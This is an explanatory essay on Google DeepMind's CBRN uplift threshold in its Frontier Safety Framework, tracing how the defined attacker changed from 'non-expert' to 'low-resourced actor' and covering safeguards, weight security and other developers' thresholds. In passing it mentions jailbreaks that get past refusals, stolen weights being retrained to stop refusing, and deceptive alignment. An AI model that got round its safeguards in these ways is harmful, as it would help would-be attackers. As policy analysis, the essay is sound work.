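# Google DeepMind's CBRN uplift threshold and the low-resourced actor

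## What the threshold is and the terms it uses

The *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out how Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that develops the Gemini models, finds and handles severe risks from its most capable models. One of those risks is that a model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack. The company's threshold for this risk is called CBRN uplift level 1. Under the framework's current version, 3.1 (2026), a model reaches the threshold when it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add to the expected harm from such attacks at a severe scale. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

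The attacker in the definition has changed twice. In version 1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, the attacker was a "non-expert", and the definition covered only biological attacks. Version 2 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), from February 2025, changed the term to "low-resourced actor". That wording lasted less than eight months, until version 3 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced it with "low to medium resourced actors" in September 2025. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps the version 3 term.

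### A company's rules for its own models

Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, described the first version as exploratory and said that the risks it addressed were still beyond the capabilities of models at the time. All three were part of the leadership behind the framework, along with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of Google DeepMind's founders. The acknowledgements list eight people as having developed the text, including Lewis Ho and Rohin Shah, who also worked on the second version, according to Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, provided some outside help.

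According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, and nine of them, including Google DeepMind, used capability thresholds. These policies began as voluntary commitments. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind, but leaves them to define the thresholds. Google DeepMind set the CBRN uplift threshold itself, and its own staff decide whether a model has crossed it.

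### Critical capability levels and uplift

CBRN uplift level 1 is one of the framework's critical capability levels, the points at which a model, without added safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind sets each level by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need to contribute to that harm. Other levels cover cyberattacks, the manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, and the automation of AI research. Since April 2026, the framework has also had a lower "tracked" level for CBRN harm that is significant but not severe.

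The words "without added safeguards" mean that the level concerns what the model is able to do. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents can still be at the level if the answers it would give without its refusal training are dangerous enough. Refusals are one of the safeguards the company may then rely on to keep the risk down. A model at the level does not make an attack certain, or even likely. In version 2, Google DeepMind described its levels as conservative and said it was not clear how far they would translate into real-world harm.

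Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with a model, compared with what the same person could do without generative AI. The baseline includes textbooks, published papers, ordinary web searches and anything else the person could get without generative AI, so it excludes earlier Gemini models and rival chatbots. A model that only repeats what a person could find in an afternoon at a library gives almost no uplift, however alarming its output looks. Dangerous help still counts in full if three other companies' chatbots already give it. OpenAI instead sets the baseline for its own biological and chemical threshold, as METR quotes it, at the tools available in 2021.

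Google DeepMind considers rival models later, when it decides whether the risk of a release is acceptable. It reasons that if a comparable model with weak safeguards is already public, one more release probably adds little risk. A model over the threshold could therefore be released with lighter safeguards than it would otherwise need, partly because another developer had already released a comparable model with weak safeguards.

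### From threat model to release

The threshold comes in the middle of a longer procedure that has stayed roughly the same through all four versions. The description below follows the order in version 3.1, with details from earlier versions where they help.

Google DeepMind uses threat modelling to work out how a model could contribute to severe harm, develops specific scenarios, and defines a critical capability level from them. An early warning evaluation tests how close a model is to that level. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses a later version if it has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier case for accepting the model's risks. Small trials with trusted testers can go ahead without an assessment if an internal governance body accepts the risk.

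The testers try to give the model the advantages that a determined user would give it, including extra computing power while it works on an answer and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a task in many steps. A model tested without them may do worse than the systems people later build on it, so the test could understate the danger.

Models also improve between rounds of testing, so a warning given only when a model reaches the critical level could come too late. The company therefore sets an alert threshold, a test result below the critical level that indicates a model may reach that level before the next assessment. In version 1, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time their "effective compute" grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The tests were meant to give warning before a model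 came within that same distance of the critical level. Effective compute combines model size, the amount of training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms into a single measure. A sixfold rise corresponds very roughly to a model two to two and a half times as large.

Version 1 also used "pass" to mean setting off the warning, which is a little confusing because a pass was the worrying result. Version 2 and later versions use the term "alert threshold" and drop the sixfold rule. Under version 3.1, an alert may be based on expert opinion and other information as well as test results.

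Once a model triggers the alert, the company analyses how close the model is to the critical capability level, consulting outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most of these plans consist mainly of safeguards. Staff build the safeguards, try to break them (known as red-teaming), and estimate the remaining risk. If the model has reached the critical capability level, they must also write a safety case, a structured, assessable argument that the risks of a given deployment have been reduced to an acceptable level. In it, they might argue that testers could rarely get around the model's refusals, that only a limited group will have access, and that people have seldom tried to misuse comparable models.

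A governance body inside Google then reviews the argument and must give its approval before external release. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an unofficial copy of version 2 in an archive of AI policy documents, names three bodies that might review a response plan: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The 2026 text refers only to "the appropriate governance function", so an outsider can no longer tell from it who gives approval. After release, the company continues to monitor for incidents and may revise the safety case in response to them.

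The CBRN chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the same order: threat modelling, assessment against the levels, independent outside testing and a conclusion. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". This is most evident when, after an alert, it decides whether the model has reached the level.

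### Why an alert is not a verdict

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory has a 100-question test on planning and troubleshooting dangerous experiments. Its specialists estimate that a model would need to answer about 90 questions correctly before it could give a low-resourced attacker seriously dangerous help. Models have recently gained up to 15 points between assessments, so the laboratory sets its alert threshold at 75.

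A new model scores 78 and sets off the alert. This is the right result because a successor might score 93 before anyone runs the test again. But the new model is still 12 points short of the mark, and nobody has found that it can give the kind of help the level describes.

In real cases, a test score can only estimate whether a model has reached the level. The 90 in the example is an estimate of how answers on a test relate to what people could do in the world, and it might be too high or too low. A model can do very well on written questions and still be little use to someone whose cell culture keeps dying. The test might also miss the kind of help that matters most. So an alert doesn't show that a model is safely below the level either, but it does oblige the company to examine the model more closely.

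If that closer look shows that the model is far from the critical capability level and its risks remain acceptable, the company may adjust the alert threshold, an option that version 3.1 spells out. If the model is close, the company has time to prepare safeguards for it or its successor. The safety case and its approval become conditions of release only if the analysis finds that the model has reached the level. The company can also apply strong safeguards early, to a model that has only reached the alert threshold, so their presence doesn't show that a model has reached the critical capability level.

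In the glossary of version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes a response plan as a way to prepare for "future models" reaching a critical capability level, which supports this reading of an alert as a forecast.

### Safeguards on use and safeguards on the weights

Deployment safeguards limit what users can obtain from a model. Some are trained into the model, such as refusing certain requests. Others operate outside it and include monitoring conversations with software, suspending accounts, checking who users are, and paying people who report ways past the refusals. A user who finds a jailbreak, a form of words that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse, has got past one of these safeguards. The company can still fix the flaw or close the account, because every request passes through its systems.

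Security safeguards protect a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that largely determine what it can do, against theft, leaks and tampering. They are information security measures, such as strict limits on which employees can reach the files. Somebody who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use or close an account, and can train it to stop refusing requests. In its post on the second version, Google DeepMind accepted that access to the weights allows the removal of most safeguards. Good deployment safeguards therefore give much less protection if a model's weights are easy to steal.

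Under version 3.1, a model that has reached the CBRN level needs adequate deployment safeguards only before external release. It needs adequate security before both external release and further development. This makes sense because someone could steal a model that the company has never released.

Google DeepMind grades security using levels aligned with a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, drew up for protecting model weights. Higher levels protect against more capable thieves, but they usually cost more and are less convenient for the developer's own researchers. Google DeepMind recommended security level 2 for CBRN uplift level 1 in versions 2 and 3, and has recommended "2+" since April 2026. It recommends level 4 for a model that could take over the work of any of Google's AI research teams. It addresses these recommendations to the whole industry, arguing that they do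 little good if only one developer follows them.

Google DeepMind chose level 2, which may look low for a capability that could contribute to mass casualties, because of the attacker it has in mind. In version 3, the company acknowledged that a leak could be highly damaging, but argued that the low to medium resourced actors who stand to gain most from the model are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft. The choice of attacker therefore affects how closely the company guards the weights, as well as what its testers look for. The reasoning has a gap, because a better-equipped group could steal the weights and pass them on to people who could never have stolen them. The extra measures in level 2+ partly close this gap, since the company directs them at insiders and at well-resourced groups outside government.

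## From "non-expert" to "low-resourced actor": May 2024 to February 2025

Google DeepMind published the first version of the framework on 17 May 2024 and planned to discuss it the following week at an AI safety summit in Seoul, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. The seven-page document, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, contains seven critical capability levels, two of them for biological attacks.

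### Two levels for biology

The forerunner of today's threshold was called "bio amateur enablement level 1". A model would reach it by "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", if this could make the person better able to cause severe harm than they would be with other means. Google justified the threshold by arguing that many dangerous biological agents were out of reach for non-experts because non-experts did not know how harmful the agents could be, how to get hold of them or how to misuse them. A language model could fill those gaps by suggesting plausible attack strategies or giving detailed instructions for making an agent.

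That argument depends on what stops amateurs. A good enough chatbot removes the obstacle if they mostly lack information, but it helps much less if they mostly lack hands-on skill or a working laboratory. Google did not argue for either view in version 1.

A model would reach the other level, "bio expert enablement level 1", by significantly helping someone with a PhD or above develop novel biological threats that could lead to "an incident of high severity". The rationale was that only a very small number of biological agents can cause harm of exceptional magnitude, so finding a way to enhance one of them, or finding a new agent that is comparably harmful, could raise the chances of a very severe attack or accident. Because the rationale included accidents, the level could also have covered an expert with no bad intentions who, with a model's help, created something that later escaped.

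Version 1 described models that help amateurs with known threats or experts with novel ones. A model that helped a trained microbiologist reproduce a known pathogen more quickly would have matched neither description. Google may have assumed that the microbiologist could manage without the model, but it did not say so.

Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons had no level. Google wrote that its existing model evaluations covered them and that they were candidates for inclusion in a later version.

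### Testing every sixfold increase

In version 1, Google planned to test models after every sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning, and it used the same interval as its margin of warning. It explained in a footnote that it wanted tests it was confident a model would "pass" before coming within that interval of the critical level.

The interval between tests and the margin have to match. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would reach the critical level at 600 units of effective compute. The test must then catch every model at 100 units or more. A model at 90 units isn't flagged, but its successor is due for testing at 540, which is still below 600. The company gets its warning in time if capability rises fairly smoothly with compute, but not if it jumps suddenly between two tests.

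The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, thought the interval between tests was too long. OpenAI had said it would test at every twofold increase in effective compute and Anthropic at every fourfold increase, so over a 64-fold increase OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. Mowshowitz argued that a longer gap makes a company rely more on its theory of how capabilities grow. He welcomed the three-month rule as better than not testing, but saw no reason to expect testing on a fixed schedule to catch problems reliably.

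### Safeguards without a trigger

After a pass, staff would draw up a response plan. Version 1 had a scale of five security levels for protecting model weights and another of four levels for safeguards on deployment:

| Deployment level | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary safety fine-tuning and filters against general misuse |
| 1 | Safeguards aimed at the specific dangerous capability, with periodic red-teaming |
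| 2 | A robustness target based on a safety case; release only after the safeguards meet it, with a red team checking them beforehand; some monitoring of large internal deployments |
| 3 | High confidence that nobody can get at the capability at all |

Level 2 also had the measurable aim of keeping the number of incidents below a preset limit. Google described the technical means of reaching level 3 as an open research problem.

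The company did not connect these levels to the capability levels, so nobody could tell from version 1 whether a model that reached the amateur biology level would need deployment level 1, 2 or 3. The two scales shared the same numbering, but "level 1" for capabilities did not correspond to "level 1" for safeguards. Google listed matching the two as future work.

Version 1 did cover the case in which a model passed the tests before suitable safeguards were ready. The company wrote that it would pause further deployment or development, or introduce additional protocols, such as more precise early warning evaluations. Either step was meant to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security, and that no model at such a level was deployed without appropriate deployment safeguards. This was slightly weaker than a promise to halt, which is how Mowshowitz read it, because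 the company could choose the additional protocols and keep working. But it was firm about the outcome, and it used "would" and "will" where the second version has "may".

### "Aim" but never "commit"

The best-known complaint about version 1 came within days, in Stein-Perlman's (2024) *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, which noted that the text often used the word "aim" but never used "commit". The sixfold testing interval was only an aim, and no test result triggered any particular safeguard. Google DeepMind did not commit to publishing its results or announcing that a model had crossed a threshold, and outsiders had no role in checking its work beyond one the company said it was exploring. Stein-Perlman credited the company for its choice of risks and its earlier research on testing dangerous capabilities.

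He also thought that the thresholds felt high. He said six of the seven levels described capabilities that would be "a Really Big Deal", but added that nobody could call a threshold too high without knowing which safeguards came with it. Mowshowitz was blunter about biology and put the amateur level very close to "critical", the top of OpenAI's scale. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post worried that if the first serious safeguards arrive only at level 1, a model slightly below it would get only the ordinary ones. The commenter doubted that existing protection against jailbreaks was good enough for such a model in biology.

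A senior DeepMind staff member, whom others in the thread call Rohin, replied to several of these points. On commitments, he wrote that the company preferred to try the framework for a while and fix any problems, because the science was at an early stage. It was running the evaluations anyway, and had published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5. He conceded that the three-month rule was badly worded. The company meant it to also cover models already in use, whose abilities can improve as people find better ways to prompt them and build tools around them. He also confirmed that "deployment" meant external deployment unless otherwise specified.

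The answer on commitments is reasonable for a pilot, which is how Google DeepMind presented version 1, but it does not refute Stein-Perlman's main point. A company that has not committed to its rules can drop them without breaking a commitment, and Google DeepMind dropped several nine months later.

In January 2025, Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised the design of the first policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, arguing that they needed a finer set of measures. He proposed tracking "precursory capabilities", which would show a model's progress well before it reached a critical level. Google DeepMind thanked Apollo Research for its input on version 2, but replaced its two biological levels with a single level for all four kinds of weapon.

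### The new definition, phrase by phrase

Google released its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) on 4 February 2025, again about a week before an international AI summit, this time in Paris, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported. The company had already used the framework in evaluating Gemini 2.0.

CBRN uplift level 1 first appeared here. A model reaches this level if people can use the model "to significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", and if the help leads to "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Almost every phrase in that definition needs some interpretation.

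Google DeepMind did not quantify "significantly assist," though it gave numbers for other levels in the same table. To reach the cyber uplift level, a model must cut the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. For the first machine learning level, Google DeepMind gave the example of doubling the pace of AI progress. Two careful specialists could look at the same biology results and disagree about whether the help was significant, and the definition would not settle the disagreement.

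Google DeepMind replaced "non-expert" with "low-resourced actor" and did not define the new term. The two terms cover different people, because a trained chemist working alone with almost no money is low-resourced but not a non-expert.

A scientific protocol is a set of instructions for a laboratory procedure. It is dual-use if it serves both legitimate research and weapons work. Growing a virus in quantity, for instance, can be a step towards a vaccine or an attack. The phrase covers coaching someone through such procedures and, on any sensible reading, helping them work out why a procedure failed. It is less clear whether it covers choosing a target, buying materials without attracting attention or releasing the finished agent. Version 1 had counted "suggesting plausible attack strategies" among the dangers. Read literally, the definition is narrower than the risk domain in version 2, which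 still covers the preparation and execution of attacks as well as the development of weapons.

The dual-use part also explains why safeguards here are awkward. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter argued in February 2025 that a system becomes much less useful in general if it has to withhold the kind of help a science tutor or reference librarian could give.

The assistance must also provide a "substantial increase in ability". Version 1 compared the model with "other means", which could have included other chatbots. In a footnote to version 2, Google set the baseline as no generative AI at all, which makes the level easier to reach.

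How to measure the increase remained unclear, because "substantial" could describe either a large relative increase or a large absolute one. If a model raises someone's chance of a successful attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance has grown tenfold, but the attack will still almost certainly fail. An increase from 20 to 30 per cent is only one half in relative terms, yet it adds more than a hundred times as much risk.

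Google DeepMind did not specify how many deaths make a "mass casualty event". Its only example of how a low-resourced actor might cause one was "a self-replicating CBRN agent". This must be a biological agent, such as a contagious pathogen, because chemicals and radioactive materials do not replicate. The company had widened the threshold to cover four kinds of weapon, but its example was of the kind that version 1 already covered.

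The phrase also narrows the range of harms covered. It would exclude a poisoning that kills a handful of people, a crop disease that ruins a harvest, and a radioactive device that makes a street uninhabitable but kills nobody. All three could plausibly have counted as "severe harm" under version 1's amateur level.

Google DeepMind cautioned that it had chosen its levels to be conservative and that their link to real-world harm was unclear. The second point is easy to accept, but the first fits a little oddly with this definition. A model would presumably reach a conservative level early, before the danger is great, and a substantial increase in someone's ability to kill large numbers of people doesn't sound early. Without a figure for "significantly" or "substantial", an outsider cannot settle whether the company or its critics had the better description.

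### What came in and what went out

Adding chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons carried out a plan announced in version 1. Some of these weapons fit the new low-resourced actor better than others. The same newsletter commenter doubted that knowledge is the main obstacle for several of them. A radiological weapon needs radioactive isotopes, and a nuclear one needs a critical mass of fissile material. No chatbot can supply either, and people with few resources are the least likely to obtain them. Chemical weapons are a better fit. The commenter thought that most of the information about making sarin was readily available, though in a less digestible form than a patient tutor would provide. A biological weapon based on a new pathogen would still require a great deal of experimental work, even with expert advice.

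Version 2 removed the separate expert level. Its definition doesn't cover a well-funded virologist who uses a model to design a more dangerous form of a pathogen, because the virologist isn't low-resourced. Google DeepMind had written the expert level for almost exactly this case. One possible defence is that a model good enough to help an expert invent something new would already be able to help a weaker actor with established procedures, so one threshold can catch both. That is plausible but not certain, because designing a new agent on a computer and talking a struggling amateur through a failed experiment are different skills, and a model could acquire the first before the second. The defence also doesn't address security, because Google DeepMind based its recommendation for protecting the weights on the weaker actor.

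Version 2 also dropped the fixed testing interval. The company intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional jump in capability. It could test more often or move the alert threshold if progress seemed to be outpacing its safety margin. A flexible rule may suit an unpredictable technology better than a sixfold multiple, but nobody can notice a missed test under it, as an outsider could in principle have done under the old rule.

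In version 2, Google DeepMind wrote that if the available safeguards might not be enough, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". In version 1, a hold had been one of two things the company would do. METR, in the March 2025 edition of its comparison of company policies, still counted Google DeepMind among the eight companies with conditions for halting deployment and the seven with conditions for halting development. That count does not measure how strictly the conditions bind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, later found that most of the twelve companies they assessed similarly put phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in front of major steps like pausing development.

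Version 2 was stricter than version 1 about public release, though. Google DeepMind replaced the four deployment levels with a single process, under which every model at a critical level needed an approved safety case before general release. The company took this process from the old deployment level 2 and explained that it was worth applying to every critical level. Under version 1, a response plan could in theory have specified only deployment level 1, which required no safety case.

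The change had some drawbacks. The new process has no incident limit fixed in advance, and it mentions red-teaming by name only for the period after release, whereas level 2 had required it before release. It no longer includes monitoring of large internal deployments. The approval rule applies only to "general availability", which Google DeepMind defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. The rule would not cover a restricted preview.

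Two smaller additions affect how far outsiders can rely on these commitments. Google DeepMind now aimed to share information with government authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". It also warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols in general, not only those for security, might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

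### How the attacker sets the security level

In version 1, Google DeepMind had five security levels but didn't recommend any of them for a particular capability. In version 2, it recommended security roughly equivalent to level 2 on the five-step RAND scale for CBRN uplift level 1. It reasoned that, despite the damage a leak could do, "low-resourced actors are unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" (exfiltration is the theft of the weights). Version 3 kept this reasoning but applied it to a wider group of attackers.

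The argument would be weaker if it were about a "non-expert" instead of a "low-resourced actor", because a rich group with no scientific training could hire hackers. It would hardly work for the experts in version 1, some of whom have state backing.

Google DeepMind's case for RAND level 2 security at its CBRN uplift level depends on the attacker having too few resources to be good at stealing models. The company recommended the same security for its cyber uplift level, but it couldn't use that argument there because the attackers are "fairly well-resourced". Instead, it reasoned that AI may strengthen cyber defence as well as attack, so the net harm of a leak is unclear and doesn't justify security measures that slow down research. It did not claim that defences against CBRN weapons would keep pace.

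Level 2, which Google DeepMind recommended for a mass-casualty capability in 2025, is also lower than a reader of version 1 might have expected. In version 1, Google DeepMind equated its own security level 1, the first step above its existing practice, with roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, because the first drew on an interim RAND paper, while the second drew on the final report and followed its general principles without adopting its list of specific measures. Version 1 also never assigned a security level to the biology thresholds, so the company did not formally lower one.

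The company described its recommendations as minimum levels and said that its own security might often exceed them. It also allowed for adjustments if, for example, a model was not meaningfully different from widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. It could also adjust them if it judged that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweighed the risks, since published weights no longer need protection from theft.

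Mowshowitz asked why Google would not have at least level 2 security for every model worth deploying. An unnamed commenter on his newsletter, writing as "we" on Google's behalf, replied, "We totally are". The commenter cited the company's practice in defending against state attackers and added that the next level up would take some work. The comment is not an official statement and does not establish its author's position at Google. If it is accurate, Google would not have had to improve its security on reaching the CBRN threshold, and the recommendation would have mattered mainly for developers with weaker defences.

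### No stated reason for the new term

Google DeepMind did not explain why "low-resourced actor" replaced "non-expert". In its announcement of version 2, it listed three main updates: the security recommendations, the more consistent process for deployment safeguards, and an approach to deceptive alignment (the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control). The list did not include the new actor, the wider range of weapons or the removal of the expert level.

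The framework's footnotes also don't explain what happened to the expert biology level. In one, Google says it removed the autonomy level, which concerned models able to acquire resources and run copies of themselves, because the new section on misalignment covers most of that risk. Another gives the reason for replacing the deployment levels. Google comes closest to explaining the biology change in its list of future work, where it mentions that it has updated its critical capability levels and the threat models behind them since version 1. A short log at the end of the document records a later correction to a broken link but not the substantive changes.

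This is a small example of a problem Stelling and colleagues found across the industry, where some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened between versions without a clear justification. When a company doesn't publish and explain its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a weakened rule from a sensible adjustment.

Any explanation for the new term is therefore inference. The more likely one is that Google DeepMind was merging an amateur level and an expert level, and wanted a term that could include some people from both. "Low-resourced" also suits the security recommendation, which needed an attacker who was unlikely to steal the weights, and neither of the old terms describes one. Nothing the company published in February 2025 shows whether it chose the term for that reason or noticed the convenience afterwards. A less likely explanation is that the wider range of weapons might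 have made expertise seem too narrow a measure, since a nuclear or radiological attack also takes materials and money. A company thinking mainly about those weapons would have had little reason to choose the actor least able to build them.

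## How a low-resourced actor differs from a low-skilled one

Google DeepMind added a glossary to the framework in version 3.1 but still did not define "resourced", the word it uses to describe the attacker. Readers have to rely on the word's ordinary meaning.

Resources are money, equipment, materials, staff, time, and access to places or supplies that are closed to most people. Skill is what a person knows and can do. Some of it comes from reading and formal training. The rest is practical know-how, often called tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and find hard to write down. For example, an experienced laboratory worker may notice that a culture is going wrong before any test confirms it.

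### Four kinds of attacker

Skill and resources can vary separately, which gives four simple cases:

| | Few resources | Ample resources |
|---|---|---|
| Little skill | An untrained person working alone | A wealthy group with no scientists |
| Much skill | A trained scientist without funds | A state weapons programme |

Version 2 replaced version 1's term "non-expert" with "low-resourced actor". The change excluded wealthy groups without expertise and included scientists without funds. Both terms cover an untrained person with little money, and neither covers a state programme.

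A model that lets an unemployed microbiologist do alone what would normally take a funded team could reach the version 2 level, but not version 1's amateur level. A model that turns members of a rich sect with no science beyond school into competent laboratory workers helps the kind of people "non-expert" describes. But on a literal reading of version 2 the sect doesn't count, because it is not short of resources.

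Real people don't always fit neatly into the grid. A hospital technician on a modest salary has little money but works around good equipment every day, so whether she is low-resourced depends on whether her employer's equipment counts as hers. Time also complicates the distinction, because an untrained person with a free year can spend it learning and may no longer be unskilled by the end.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

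Few groups outside governments have seriously tried to build weapons of this kind. The best-known is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum was rich and had recruited science graduates, which puts it between the wealthy group with no scientists and the state programme. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts*, calls its biological programme the most extensive that anyone has uncovered outside a government.

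Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it has drawn far less attention than the cult's successful chemical attacks, presumably in part because so little information was available. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) filled some of that gap in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study of both programmes that drew on key insiders, some of them in prison and on death row.

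The case is useful here because one organisation, drawing on the same funds, succeeded with chemicals and failed with biology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the research on it. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) news item about the study's launch there, quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas appropriately trained people working with chemicals can follow a recipe. On his account, a group with money can get a recipe but can't always acquire the hands-on skill. This is only one organisation, though, and its two programmes differed in more than the skills they needed, so other causes may explain part of the difference in results.

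Aum's money let it keep trying after failures. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult, but a group needs funds as well as determination to continue. Extra attempts can greatly improve the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt at a difficult project has an independent 10 per cent chance of success. A person who can afford one attempt has a 10 per cent chance overall, while a group that can afford ten has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If a model doubles the chance on each attempt, the person's chance rises by 10 percentage points to 20 per cent, and the group's rises by 24 points to 89 per cent.

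So a definition limited to the poorest attackers may exclude some of the people whose ability to cause harm a model increases most. Google DeepMind's later wording, "low to medium resourced actors", partly addresses this.

The other case is the anthrax letters sent to US news organisations and Congress in 2001. Bleek counts the letters and Aum's programme as the only two known non-state efforts of their type. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the sender was a microbiologist at an Army biodefence laboratory. He had died in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested that conclusion. If it is right, the sender was an expert with no staff or fortune, but he had access to an excellent government-funded laboratory.

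A threshold written for non-experts would not cover an expert who has few resources of his own but could access more through his job. One written for low-resourced actors would cover him only if it excludes the resources available to him through that job.

Neither case involves an untrained person working alone, the kind of attacker most developers' thresholds are written for. The lack of such examples fits the view that lack of skill and lack of resources have both been real barriers, but it doesn't show how far a capable model would lower them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* lists case studies among the sources for the company's attack scenarios, alongside public literature, expert surveys and staff judgement. It describes the resulting estimates of harm as "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical and empirical data.

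### What each wording asks a tester to measure

A test for the low-skilled attacker measures whether a model can replace expertise. The natural design is an uplift study, in which researchers recruit people without relevant training, give some of them the model and the rest ordinary sources, and compare how well they do on the same harmless tasks. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers give everyone the same time and, if the study involves practical work, the same bench, equipment and supplies. This removes the resource barrier for everyone, so the study estimates how much the model helps an untrained person who already has a laboratory.

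A test for the low-resourced attacker would also have to compare the cheapest workable plan with the model and without it. It would measure whether the model lets the attacker succeed with less money, fewer people or less time, and whether the plan still depends on supplies that sellers restrict. The participants would have to include trained people as well as novices, because both can be poor. Some of this is hard to test. Researchers can watch volunteers carry out a harmless procedure, but they can't reasonably send them out to buy restricted materials and see who gets caught. Much of the evidence would have to come from paper exercises that specialists judge.

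A model can meet one of the two tests and fail the other. For example, a laboratory project might normally require a doctorate and $400,000. Model A teaches well enough that someone who has taken a single university science course can do the work, but the project still costs $400,000. Model B cuts the cost to $20,000 by organising the work better, but only someone with the doctorate can follow its advice.

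Model A removes the skill barrier, which is the only one the wealthy group faces, and Model B removes the resource barrier, which is the only one the poor scientist faces. Neither model helps the other of these two actors, and neither is enough for an untrained person with no money, who faces both barriers. A study that gave novices free use of a laboratory would identify Model A as dangerous but miss the danger of Model B.

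The version 2 definition combines parts of both tests. It describes the attacker by resources, but it describes the help as assistance with "dual-use scientific protocols", which is mostly know-how. A tester who followed it literally would measure a model's scientific coaching and then ask how much that coaching would help someone with very little money.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) offers a more practical list of five tasks for checking whether a model does significantly better than other available sources: generating or assessing ideas for a threat, helping to acquire materials and equipment, helping with design and troubleshooting, helping with release, and carrying out biological research on its own. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Acquisition is largely a resource problem, while troubleshooting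 is largely a skill problem. Autonomous research is both, because a model that can plan and run research cycles replaces trained people and saves their wages.

The Forum recommends uplift studies to test whether a model helps non-experts troubleshoot, and says they may also give some insight into acquisition. It treats the five tasks as a group and warns against relying on any one evaluation. It also acknowledges that information alone may not enable anyone to meet practical requirements, such as access to a laboratory, so it wants developers to use the threshold mainly as a prompt for further assessment or safeguards.

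### How other developers describe the attacker

The Forum published that brief in May 2025, three months after version 2 of the framework. It reported that its members' biological thresholds were typically "slight variations" on the core question of whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The Forum called this "non-expert uplift" and described an emerging consensus around it. It counted Google DeepMind's threshold among these variations, although the version 2 definition does not mention expertise.

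In the Forum's fuller account, a model crosses the threshold when its help meaningfully reduces the "expertise, resources, or time" that low-skill attackers would normally need. A model that only saved these attackers money could therefore qualify. But because the definition is limited to low-skill attackers, it would not cover a skilled scientist with little money.

A month later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) described the same worry in terms of resources. It said that developers focus particularly on AI giving "less-resourced actors" capabilities that only a few well-resourced ones had before. It also gave the example of low-skilled actors building chemical weapons "previously restricted to well-resourced states", as if well-resourced were the opposite of low-skilled. The industry seems to have used "low-skilled" and "low-resourced"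 more or less interchangeably, and Google DeepMind may have too.

The thresholds differ more than the Forum's summary suggests. The Anthropic and OpenAI rows below use the wording the Forum recorded in May 2025. The Meta row comes from version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Developer | Less capable attacker | Resources assumed for that attacker | More capable attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
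| Anthropic | People with "basic STEM backgrounds" | Funding and up to a year | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Not stated | An expert developing a highly dangerous novel threat |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Not stated | High-skilled groups, well-resourced or with extensive resources |

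Anthropic's wording is the clearest on this point. It assumes that the attackers have funding and a year to spend but start with no specialised expertise, so the question is only about skill. Its attacker is roughly a wealthy group with no scientists, which a literal reading of "low-resourced" leaves out. The wording also mattered in practice. Anthropic said it once tightened its safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic STEM backgrounds who tried to develop CBRN weapons.

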